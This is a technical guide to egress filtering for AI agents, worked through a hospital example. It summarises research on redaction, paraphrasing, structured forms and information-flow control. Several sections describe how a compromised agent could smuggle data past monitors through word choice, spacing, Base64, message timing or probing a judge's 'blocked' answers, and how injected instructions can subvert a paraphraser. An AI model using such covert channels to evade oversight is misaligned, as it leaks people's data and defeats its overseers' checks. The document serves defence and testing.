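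A paraphraser that preserves meaning can't remove data encoded in the meaning. If a compromised sender asks about a failed export when a secret bit is 0 and a failed import when it is 1, a perfect paraphrase keeps the difference. Commands and error messages are also a problem because the receiver often needs them word for word. If the paraphraser leaves them unchanged, the attacker can hide data in them instead of in the surrounding prose.

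The paraphraser also has to run on the owner's side of the trust boundary, and it can follow instructions hidden in the text it rewrites. Metere's version uses a fixed prompt telling the model to treat the text purely as data, which lowers this risk without removing it. If the model is unavailable, that version sends the original text. A filter that relies on paraphrasing should block the message instead.

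### Hidden data that a filter can't detect

Leaving most messages alone and blocking only those with hidden data would be simpler but unsafe. If the sender and receiver share a key or a private convention, they can hide data in messages that follow the same statistical pattern as innocent ones. Denamganaï explains that a monitor that reads only the messages then does no better than chance. If the monitor raises no alarm, the hospital still doesn't know whether data is leaking.

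The strongest of these methods need control over how the model picks each word. An attacker who has only injected instructions probably lacks that control, but one who has replaced the agent's software has it. A detector is still worth running because it catches careless attackers. Denamganaï instead proposes testing whether the receiver reacts to a message's exact wording more than an uninvolved agent would. The test replays the receiver's recorded prompts with the message reworded, which the hospital can't do with another company's agent.

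### Measuring what gets through

Metere's system, published in May 2026, combines most of these measures in one egress monitor, a filter that every outgoing message must pass. Its text part has ten stages, which include normalising the text, searching for credentials, replacing synonyms with one standard word, paraphrasing with a model, and controlling when messages leave. By default, only normalisation and the credential search change or block text. The other stages record what they would have done, so the owner can see how much legitimate traffic they would disrupt before switching them on.

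To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in a message and others that try to recover them after filtering. The measure of what survives is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) )

Here X is the hidden bit, Y is the bit that the receiver recovers, and p is how often each value or pair of values occurs. The result is 1 bit if X is 0 or 1 equally often and Y always equals X, and 0 if Y is unrelated to X. A receiver who is right 75% of the time gets only 0.19 bits per hidden bit, because guessing alone would be right 50% of the time. The capacity reduction is 1 − I(X;Y), after a correction for small samples, which tend to show some information even where there is none.

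| Where the test hid data | Reduction, default setting | Reduction, all stages enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters (three kinds) | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing | 0% | 100% |
| Punctuation | 0% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Base64 | 0% | 100% |
| Timing of messages | not given | 100% |
| Reported mean | 60.2% | 100% |

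The mean of 60.2% is misleading because, in the default setting, each method in the table either failed completely or worked perfectly, and an attacker would use one that worked. The monitor flagged the methods that worked in every trial, so an owner who read the log would have found out, but only after the data had left. The mean also can't be checked, because Metere says it covers eleven channels but the results list ten, and the nine with a default figure average 55.6%.

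The 100% figure shows that the monitor defeated these particular programs. Metere wrote both the defence and the attacks, ran only 20 trials for each combination, and works for Enclawed, the firm behind the system. The benchmark excluded the paraphrasing model because its output varies and the test had to be repeatable. Where the recovery program found no hidden bits, a better one might have found some. An attacker who knew which synonyms the monitor replaces could use others. The benchmark didn't measure damage to ordinary queries, so it doesn't show whether a coding agent could still answer well with every stage enforced.

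Even with a perfect text filter, the sender can convey one bit each time it chooses whether to send a message or stay silent. If the hospital allows 20 queries a day at fixed times, a compromised agent could send an AWS key in 12 days by using some of those times and skipping others. Sending filler messages at the unused times would hide the pattern if the receiver couldn't tell them from real queries. Metere's monitor can send filler, but doesn't by default.

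### Replacing free text with a form

A form removes most of the sender's choice of wording. If a field accepts one of n listed values, it carries at most log₂ n bits, and the fields' bits add up. The hospital could replace free text with this form:

| Field | Listed values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 32 | 5 bits |
| Version | 16 | 4 bits |
| Operation | 8 | 3 bits |
| Error code | 256 | 8 bits |
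| Kind of help wanted | 4 | 2 bits |
| Whole form | about 4.2 million combinations | 22 bits |

A 500-character message can carry 3,000 bits in Base64, or about 83 bits in prose, assuming one bit per word. An AWS key would need 11 forms, but a six-digit login code needs only 20 bits and would still fit in one. The form protects much better against accidental leaks than against deliberate ones, because no field accepts harbour-lamp or Dana Whitfield's name.

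These figures hold only if the filter fixes the order of the fields and counts a blank as one of the listed values. A 100-character comment field would add as many as 600 bits. Number fields also carry more than they seem to. For example, a port number has 65,536 possible values, so it can carry 16 bits.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) applies such forms to the messages a user's assistant receives from outside agents that sell travel, property or insurance. A language model first converts each message into fields such as room type and price per night. Ordinary code then checks each value against a list or a type, such as a number or a date, and discards whatever doesn't fit. The code also replaces names with labels such as hotel_3, because a hostile agent could put instructions in a hotel's name. If the outside agent asks for the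 user's prescriptions to check "medical compatibility", the request doesn't get through, because the form has no field for it.

A second firewall makes the user's data less precise before the assistant sees it, for instance by turning a home address into "London region". This firewall never reads the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules for both firewalls from example conversations. The forms have 112 to 217 fields, depending on the subject.

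Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the system with 864 attacks. Privacy attacks try to get the assistant to reveal personal data, and security attacks try to change what it does. With GPT-5 in every role, the share of privacy attacks that succeeded fell from 84.7% to 10.2% across the three subjects, and the share of security attacks fell from 60.4% to 3.4%. For travel, they also tested each firewall alone:

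| Protection | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Less precise user data | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Forms for incoming messages | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The forms alone prevented more privacy leaks than the less precise data did, even though they don't change outgoing text. An honest assistant discloses much less if persuasion and improper questions never reach it. The protection did little harm to usefulness. Under privacy attacks, the rating of GPT-5's travel plans rose from 8.07 to 8.42, though the share of required parts that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed in its plans fell from 90.5% to 86.7%.

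Making data less precise also worked much better than a filter that either passes or blocks each item. For two of the user profiles, 67.3% of the travel privacy attacks succeeded against such a filter, compared with 5.5% against the two firewalls. The filter passed anything relevant to the trip in full. Most of the remaining leaks through the firewalls were slightly too exact details, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough.

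The experiment used an honest assistant, so it didn't test encoded exfiltration. The assistant's messages were still free text, and a compromised assistant could have hidden data in them. Using forms for outgoing messages would fix this, but forms suit some subjects better than others. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect code generation and general problem-solving to need many more text fields. The hospital's form can report an error that has a standard code but can't describe an unfamiliar one.

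### Restricting what the sender may send after reading

Information-flow control labels data and everything derived from it. Suppose the hospital labels Dana Whitfield's record as private. Once the agent has read the record, all its later text is labeled private too, and a strict rule blocks the agent from sending any of that text to an outside receiver. Encoding the data doesn't help an attacker, because the text has the same label in Base64 as in plain English. But the strict rule also blocks a harmless question about psql, so most systems allow exceptions.

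*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a system, called FlowSeal. It bases its labels on facts such as who sent an email or who owns a document. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share, allows messages to approved receivers and blocks those to banned ones. For any other receiver, a separate language model compares the message with the private records that the agent may have used, and answers only "safe" or "blocked". The outside party can't persuade this model with a story, because it doesn't see the conversation.

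The tests used attacks in which an outside party tricks an honest agent. In one, the attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. This extracted 52.2% of the private items from an agent whose prompt told it to check for consent, and 0.5% when FlowSeal was used. In another, the attacker mixes true and false claims about someone and asks the agent to delete the false ones, which reveals the true ones. FlowSeal reduced leakage from this attack from 75.6% to 2.3%.

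The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences. FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and increased the running time by 37%, mainly because a blocked agent rewrites its message and tries again. FlowSeal also made the agent too cautious about sharing. When the data's owner was willing to consent, the agent shared the requested items in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the four other defences tested, partly because it asked for consent less often.

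The results depend heavily on the model that judges exceptions:

| Judge of exceptions | Private items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Every task failed under the strict rule because every receiver in the test was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent. The exceptions make the system usable but again leave room for hidden data. The judge reads the message, so a compromised agent could encode a secret in a form that the judge doesn't recognise, and each "blocked" answer would help the agent find such a form. Shim and colleagues assumed an honest agent and didn't test this.

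They also tried the forms from the Firewalls paper as a filter on outgoing messages, without the firewall that makes data less precise. With this setup, the shared-document attack extracted 62.2% of the private items, and the agent completed only 25.1% of ordinary tasks. These results are weak evidence about the original system, which applies the forms to incoming messages and relies on both firewalls.

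The hospital could keep the strict rule and still ask questions by using two agents. The first reads the private records and fills in the five-field form. The second has no access to the records and writes the query from the form alone, so the query's text can reveal at most 22 bits about them, however long it is. Each follow-up question that needs another form can reveal up to 22 more bits. The second agent can also read the coding agent's replies safely, because a hidden instruction in them couldn't make it leak records it has never seen. Neither research team tested this arrangement.

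## Putting the filter together and testing it

A filter can fail even if each of its parts works. The steps may run in the wrong order, a message may bypass them, or the software may send the text anyway when a detector crashes. These faults are easy to miss because queries still go out and useful answers still come back.

### The order of the steps

A workable order for an outbound filter is:

1. Minimise the query. A detail that the sender leaves out needs no detector. This step also relies on a model's judgement, so the steps that check the model's work have to come after it.
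2. Normalise the text and decode any encoded strings, so that the detectors can recognise harbour-lamp in Base64 or with an invisible character in it.
3. Run all the detectors before changing anything, because a placeholder may replace a word that another detector needs as a clue.
4. Replace what they found.
5. Scan the complete request again in the form in which it will leave.
6. Apply the length limit. Placeholders change the length, and an earlier cut could leave part of a key that no rule matches.
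7. Log the final version, so that the record matches what the receiver gets.
8. Send the message, but only if every step finished without an error.

The second scan is necessary because changing a text can create a dangerous string. MITRE's *CWE-179*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, describes a program that rejects folder names containing two dots in a row and then deletes every tilde. An attacker who enters `.~.` passes the check, and the deletion leaves two dots in a row. Similarly, a compromised sender could insert a name in the middle of a password, and a filter that deletes the name would restore the password.

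Replacement can also leave fragments of personal data in the text. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes redactors that go through the detections from left to right and skip any that overlaps an earlier one. If a name detector marks "Dana Whitfield (EMP" and another rule marks "EMP-20417", the redactor skips the second detection and lets "-20417" through. A safer filter would remove everything that either detection covers.

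NIST, the US standards institute, has similar rules in its catalogue of security controls, mainly for equipment that passes data between networks with different classification levels. It recommends running the filters one after another, because a message can bypass one of them if they run in parallel. A separate program should check that each filter finished without errors and in the right order.

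### The hospital's query, step by step

The hospital's local model first drops the doctor's name, the phrase about the only cardiologist and the AWS key, because the coding agent needs none of them. It adds the error message, which the original query lacked:

> A psql export of one staff record fails. I ran PGPASSWORD=harbour-lamp psql -h db7.internal. Error: invalid input syntax for type integer: "EMP-20417"

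Three of the six sensitive items are still there because the model quoted the command and the error word for word. If someone had copied the password from a chat along with an invisible character, normalisation would remove the character and the filter would report it to the agent in case it is relevant to the fault.

The detectors can now match harbour-lamp against the hospital's list of passwords and db7.internal against its list of host names. A custom rule finds the staff number. The filter also searches for "Dana" and "Whitfield", because it knows whose record the agent is exporting. Yashwant and colleagues use this rule for any person whom the system already knows it is handling. Here it finds nothing, but it would have caught the surname if the local model had left it in. After replacement, the query is:

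> A psql export of one staff record fails. I ran `PGPASSWORD=[SECRET_1] psql -h [HOST_1]` and got the error `invalid input syntax for type integer: "[ID_1: three letters, hyphen, five digits]"`.

The second scan finds Dana Whitfield's name and the AWS key. The client program attached the conversation history when it assembled the request, and the history includes the agent's first draft. The coding agent doesn't need the history, so the filter removes it and scans once more. The remaining text has 177 characters, within a limit of 500. The filter logs and sends it.

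The coding agent can now see that the database expects a whole number but the script supplies letters and a hyphen. When the coding agent's answer arrives, the filter restores the host name and the staff number but leaves [SECRET_1] in place, because separate code supplies the password.

If the local model had kept the phrase about the only cardiologist, the later steps probably wouldn't have caught it. The sequence also depends on the agent being honest, because a compromised agent could still hide data in its choice of words. The hospital would need fixed forms to limit that.

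### Where to intercept

Coding assistants let their owners attach hooks, which are programs that the assistant runs automatically at fixed points. GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks*, the documentation for the company's scanner ggshield, describes three such points:

- before the user's prompt goes to the model
- before the assistant uses a tool, for example to read a file or call an outside service
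- after the tool has run, when its output goes to the model

One agent usually reaches another through a tool, so a hook that runs before tool calls can inspect the hospital's query. The other two hooks help keep secrets out of the context the agent uses to write its queries. A prompt hook can block a password a user pastes, and an output hook can block the AWS key when the agent reads the configuration file.

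GitGuardian's scanner covers nine assistants. It can block a tool call in all nine and a prompt in eight, but it has less control over tool output. It can withhold the output of any tool in Codex and Mistral Vibe, and the output of commands and file reads in Claude Code. In five others, it can only notify the user after the model has received the secret. The ninth runs no hook at that stage. This is an improvement on April 2026, when Help Net Security's *Product showcase* described the output check as notification only. Sonar's *secrets scanning* hooks can redact a secret in Codex's tool output, and they replace the whole output if redaction fails.

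A hook that runs before a tool call can inspect the command `python export.py` but not what that program then sends over the network. Multi-agent systems may have no hooks at all. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, found leaks in 68.8% of the messages between agents, and none of the frameworks it tested could intercept those messages. Checking only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the violations in 4,979 recorded runs.

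The hospital therefore also needs to route all traffic to outside agents through a proxy and block every other route with a firewall. The proxy is the best place to run the full sequence because it can read the complete request, including the history.

GitGuardian's hooks send the text to the company's servers for scanning, so the company becomes another receiver. A hospital that doesn't want this has to run its detectors on its own machines.

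### When a detector fails

If a detector crashes or takes too long, the filter can either send the text unchecked (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed). Coding assistants and scanners often fail open by default. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Claude Code hook blocks an action if it exits with code 2. Most programs report an error with code 1, and Claude Code then lets the action go ahead unless the hook's output specifies otherwise. The action also usually goes ahead if the hook times out or a typo in the settings stops it from starting. An owner can change this by setting `onFailure` to "block".

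ggshield has a setting of its own for cases in which it runs but can't scan, for example because nobody has logged in. GitGuardian's *ggshield secret scan ai-hook* says that the default is "allow", with a warning to the user. The hospital has to change both settings, because ggshield's own can't help if ggshield doesn't start.

Failing open lowers the filter's real recall. If a detector with 98% recall is down 1% of the time, the share of secrets that gets through rises from 2% to about 3%. An attacker can raise that share much further by sending text long enough to make the detector time out. Failing closed stops the agent's work whenever the detector is down, and users may then look for a way around the filter. For a query that might contain a hospital's passwords, the interruption usually does less harm than a leak.

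A detection can also be uncertain. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter whose strict mode refuses the whole request if any detection has a confidence below 0.5.

The filter's designer also has to decide what the sender is told when the filter blocks a message. GitGuardian's scanner names the secret it found so that the developer or agent can remove it and try again. NIST's catalogue includes a control that withholds such feedback when a message fails a format check, because an attacker could learn from it. Detailed feedback suits an honest agent, but if the hospital suspects that the agent is compromised, the details should go to a person instead.

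### Keeping the log from becoming a leak

NIST recommends recording the filter's action and result for each message. The log should include the time, the receiver, the rules that matched, the type and number of items replaced, the message length and the decision. It should not include the original text or the removed values. If the hospital needs to know whether two messages contained the same password, the log can store a keyed fingerprint of each password.

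Many companies also use monitoring tools that store every prompt and answer. If the filter runs before these tools record the prompt, they receive placeholders instead of the real values. Yashwant and colleagues give this as a reason to redact before the call. The tools should also record the answer before the filter restores the real values.

A log of the final text still contains every secret that the filter missed. The hospital needs this log to find out what leaked, so it should keep the log but encrypt it, let few people read it and delete it after a fixed period. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can use even a log without any text to work out which agents handle sensitive operations and who has access to them.

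Other copies are easy to forget. When GitGuardian's scanner withholds a tool's output from Codex or Mistral Vibe, the assistant still writes the raw output to a session file on the user's computer. The table that links placeholders to real values is another copy, which LLM-Redactor keeps only in memory and discards after each request. If the program crashes, nobody can put the real values back into the answer, but Agyemang and colleagues consider that better than storing them on disk.

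### What LLM-Redactor measured

In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues published a test of eight ways to protect a prompt, separately and in combination. Four are practical today: answering locally, redacting, rephrasing with a local model and adding random noise. The researchers mostly simulated the others, which include running the remote model in protected hardware and computing on encrypted text.

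They generated 1,300 synthetic prompts from templates and labelled 4,014 sensitive items in them. Their combined leak rate counts an item as leaked if the receiver gets all of it or at least four consecutive characters of it.

| | Personal data | Secrets | Indirect identity | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Labelled items | 1,946 | 730 | 220 | 1,118 |
| Leak rate, patterns alone | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
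| Leak rate, with name recognition added | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Leak rate, with rephrasing also added | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Leak rate, local answers but no redaction | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Leak rate, full combination | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |
| Prompts answered locally | 94.4% | 74.7% | 54.0% | 38.0% |

The full combination answers a prompt locally if it can, and otherwise redacts and rephrases it before sending. It answered 94.4% of the personal-data prompts locally, so the 0.6% figure is low mostly because few prompts were sent. The row for local answers without redaction helps separate the two effects. The prompts sent in that set-up contained 6.3% of all the labelled items. If the full combination sent the same prompts, redaction and rephrasing let through 0.6 out of 6.3, or about one item in ten. The same calculation gives about 26% for secrets,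 52% for company code and 93% for indirect identity.

The 94.4% may not carry over to real traffic. A 3-billion-parameter model decided which prompts were simple enough to answer locally, and it chose most of the personal-data prompts because their templates were simple. The researchers did not measure the quality of a small model's answers to these prompts. An agent that asks for outside help only after its own model has failed will answer far fewer of its queries locally.

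With name recognition, no email addresses, phone numbers or social security numbers got through whole, but 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names did. Employee numbers leaked 79.8% of the time until the researchers added one rule, which matches EMP followed by a hyphen and four to six digits and cut the rate to zero. The rule would catch EMP-20417 but not "staff no. 20417", which a real employee might well write.

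Rephrasing was supposed to help hide people who can be identified indirectly, such as a finance director whose wife works for a competitor. The researchers gave a small judge model 20 of these prompts, before and after filtering, told it who was meant and asked whether the text identified that person or organisation. The answer was yes for 95% of the unfiltered prompts, 95% after redaction and 100% after rephrasing. The difference is a single prompt, so neither method had any visible effect. The test is easier for the judge than for a stranger, who wouldn't know whom to look for.

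Redaction made the answers worse. Judge models preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the redacted one in 78% of 50 comparisons for personal data and 80% of 50 for secrets. A judge from a different model family preferred it in 75% of 20 comparisons. Agyemang and colleagues call the loss modest, but these percentages don't measure how much worse the answers were. A small local model wrote all the answers, and a stronger one might handle placeholders better.

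Redaction with name recognition typically took 14 to 28 milliseconds, depending on the type of prompt, and rephrasing raised this to between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds. Noise added almost no time, but the leak rate for personal data was slightly higher with it (17.6%) than without it (15.3%).

Yashwant and colleagues got much better results with similar tools. On 100 synthetic résumés, their patterns caught 88.9% of 900 personal values, and all three designs that added name recognition caught 100%. The fastest took 13 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for a typical model call, so speed is no reason to leave out name recognition. But every résumé had the same layout, and the names that the patterns missed all came from a list of five. The 100% result shows that the software recognised those five names, but is weak evidence of how it would do on a hospital's queries.

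### What recall means at volume

A recall of 98% sounds high, but an agent sends many queries. If a detector has recall r and its misses are independent of one another, the chance that all of n secrets stay hidden is rⁿ. For 100 secrets at 98% recall, this is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the filter hides all of them only about 13% of the time.

| Recall | 10 secrets | 100 secrets | 1,000 secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
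| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Misses are rarely independent, because a scanner without a rule for some type of key misses every key of that type. If the 100 secrets are all the same password, the filter catches either all of them or none. It still misses two in 100 on average, but the misses occur together.

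A second scanner helps if it misses different things from the first. In Apiiro's study, Gitleaks and TruffleHog together missed 19% of the files with secrets. Their separate miss rates were 49.7% and 42.7%, so they would have missed 21% together if their misses were independent. Running both was therefore about as useful as one could hope. NIST also recommends independent filters built from different code.

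### A test plan

The hospital should start with a random sample of its own outgoing messages, saved before filtering in a store as well protected as its passwords. It can have two people label the sensitive items. They also have to read the messages in which the filter found nothing, because checking only its detections measures precision but not recall. The people who write the rules should not see this sample, or the filter will score higher than it would on new messages.

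The sample has to be large. If a filter catches all n secrets in the sample, the hospital can be 95% confident that recall is at least r once rⁿ is below 0.05. Showing 98% recall takes 149 secrets without a miss, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. If one query in 200 contains a secret, finding 149 secrets means reading about 30,000 queries.

Artificial keys can provide some of the test cases. A program can generate keys of every type the hospital uses and place them in many settings, as Mishra's boundary tests did. This variety matters more than the number of keys. The settings should include ones common in agents' queries, such as the end of a sentence, a quoted command, a web address, Base64 and the characters just before the length limit.

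To test the complete route, the hospital can plant a canary credential in a file that the agent reads, ask the agent for help with a related task and check whether the key arrives at a receiver the hospital controls. The canary has to be a working key to an empty account, like those in the Dragos experiment, because some scanners ignore dead keys. GitGuardian's hosted service, for instance, lets through any secret it has checked and found invalid, so an invented key could make a working filter look broken. A scanner that checks whether the key works will also set off the canary's alarm, so the hospital should know which address the scanner uses in order to recognize those alarms.

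The results should list recall and leak rate separately for each type of data, because an average can look good when the filter catches thousands of email addresses but misses every database password. The hospital should also count false alarms per thousand messages, and run a set of real tasks with and without the filter to compare how many the receiver solves. The unfiltered runs must use a receiver on the hospital's own machines so that the test doesn't leak data.

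The hospital should also break the filter on purpose by stopping the detector, cancelling its login, filling the log's disk and sending a message that is too long to scan in time. After each fault, the filter should let nothing through. ggshield has a command that checks whether its hooks are installed and its login works. Without this check, a computer with an expired login looks much like one with nothing to block.

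The filter needs a separate test against a compromised sender, in which someone who knows the filter's rules tries to send random bits past it. The score is the number of bits the receiver recovers per message, as in Metere's test of the egress monitor. NIST recommends running exfiltration tests regularly. The hospital should also repeat all the tests whenever the model, the agent's tools or the rules change.

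### After a leak

Organisations often find leaks too late to stop them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Of those who had experienced data loss, 16% said data loss prevention software had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the 16% as a share of detections rather than respondents, and adds that organisations caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

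The alliance is a non-profit, but it worked with Jazz, a company that sells a competing kind of data loss prevention and benefits if the older kind looks weak. The 16% is also not a general success rate, because an organisation whose software had blocked everything might report no data loss, and its successes would not count. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a report on the sensitive data that had gone to AI tools in the past 30 days, so after a leak the others may not know which keys to replace.

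If a secret has reached a receiver, the hospital should take these steps:

1. Replace the key. The hospital creates a new one, switches its programs over and revokes the old one. If the key opens a lot, it should revoke first and accept the interruption, because thieves have tried stolen keys within seconds.
2. Check what the key has done since the leak. The thieves in the Dragos experiment tried to create users of their own, and such an account keeps working after the key is dead.
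3. Search the logs for the same secret in other messages and for other secrets that the same fault let through.
4. Delete the remaining copies, including the assistant's session files, and ask the receiver to delete its own. The hospital usually can't verify that the receiver has done so.
5. Find out why the agent could read the secret, and move it out of the agent's reach.
6. Add the case to the test set, with an invented key in place of the real one.

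A secret doesn't need replacing if the filter blocked it before it was sent. GitGuardian applies this rule to tool output. The key is still safe if the scanner withheld the output from the model, but it counts as exposed if the scanner could only notify the user. A copy in a local session file isn't by itself a reason to replace the key.

The hospital can't replace personal data. If information about Dana Whitfield's sick leave has reached the coding agent's provider, the hospital has to work out what harm could follow and whether it must tell her. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the hospital has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A log of what was sent and who received it makes that deadline much easier to meet.
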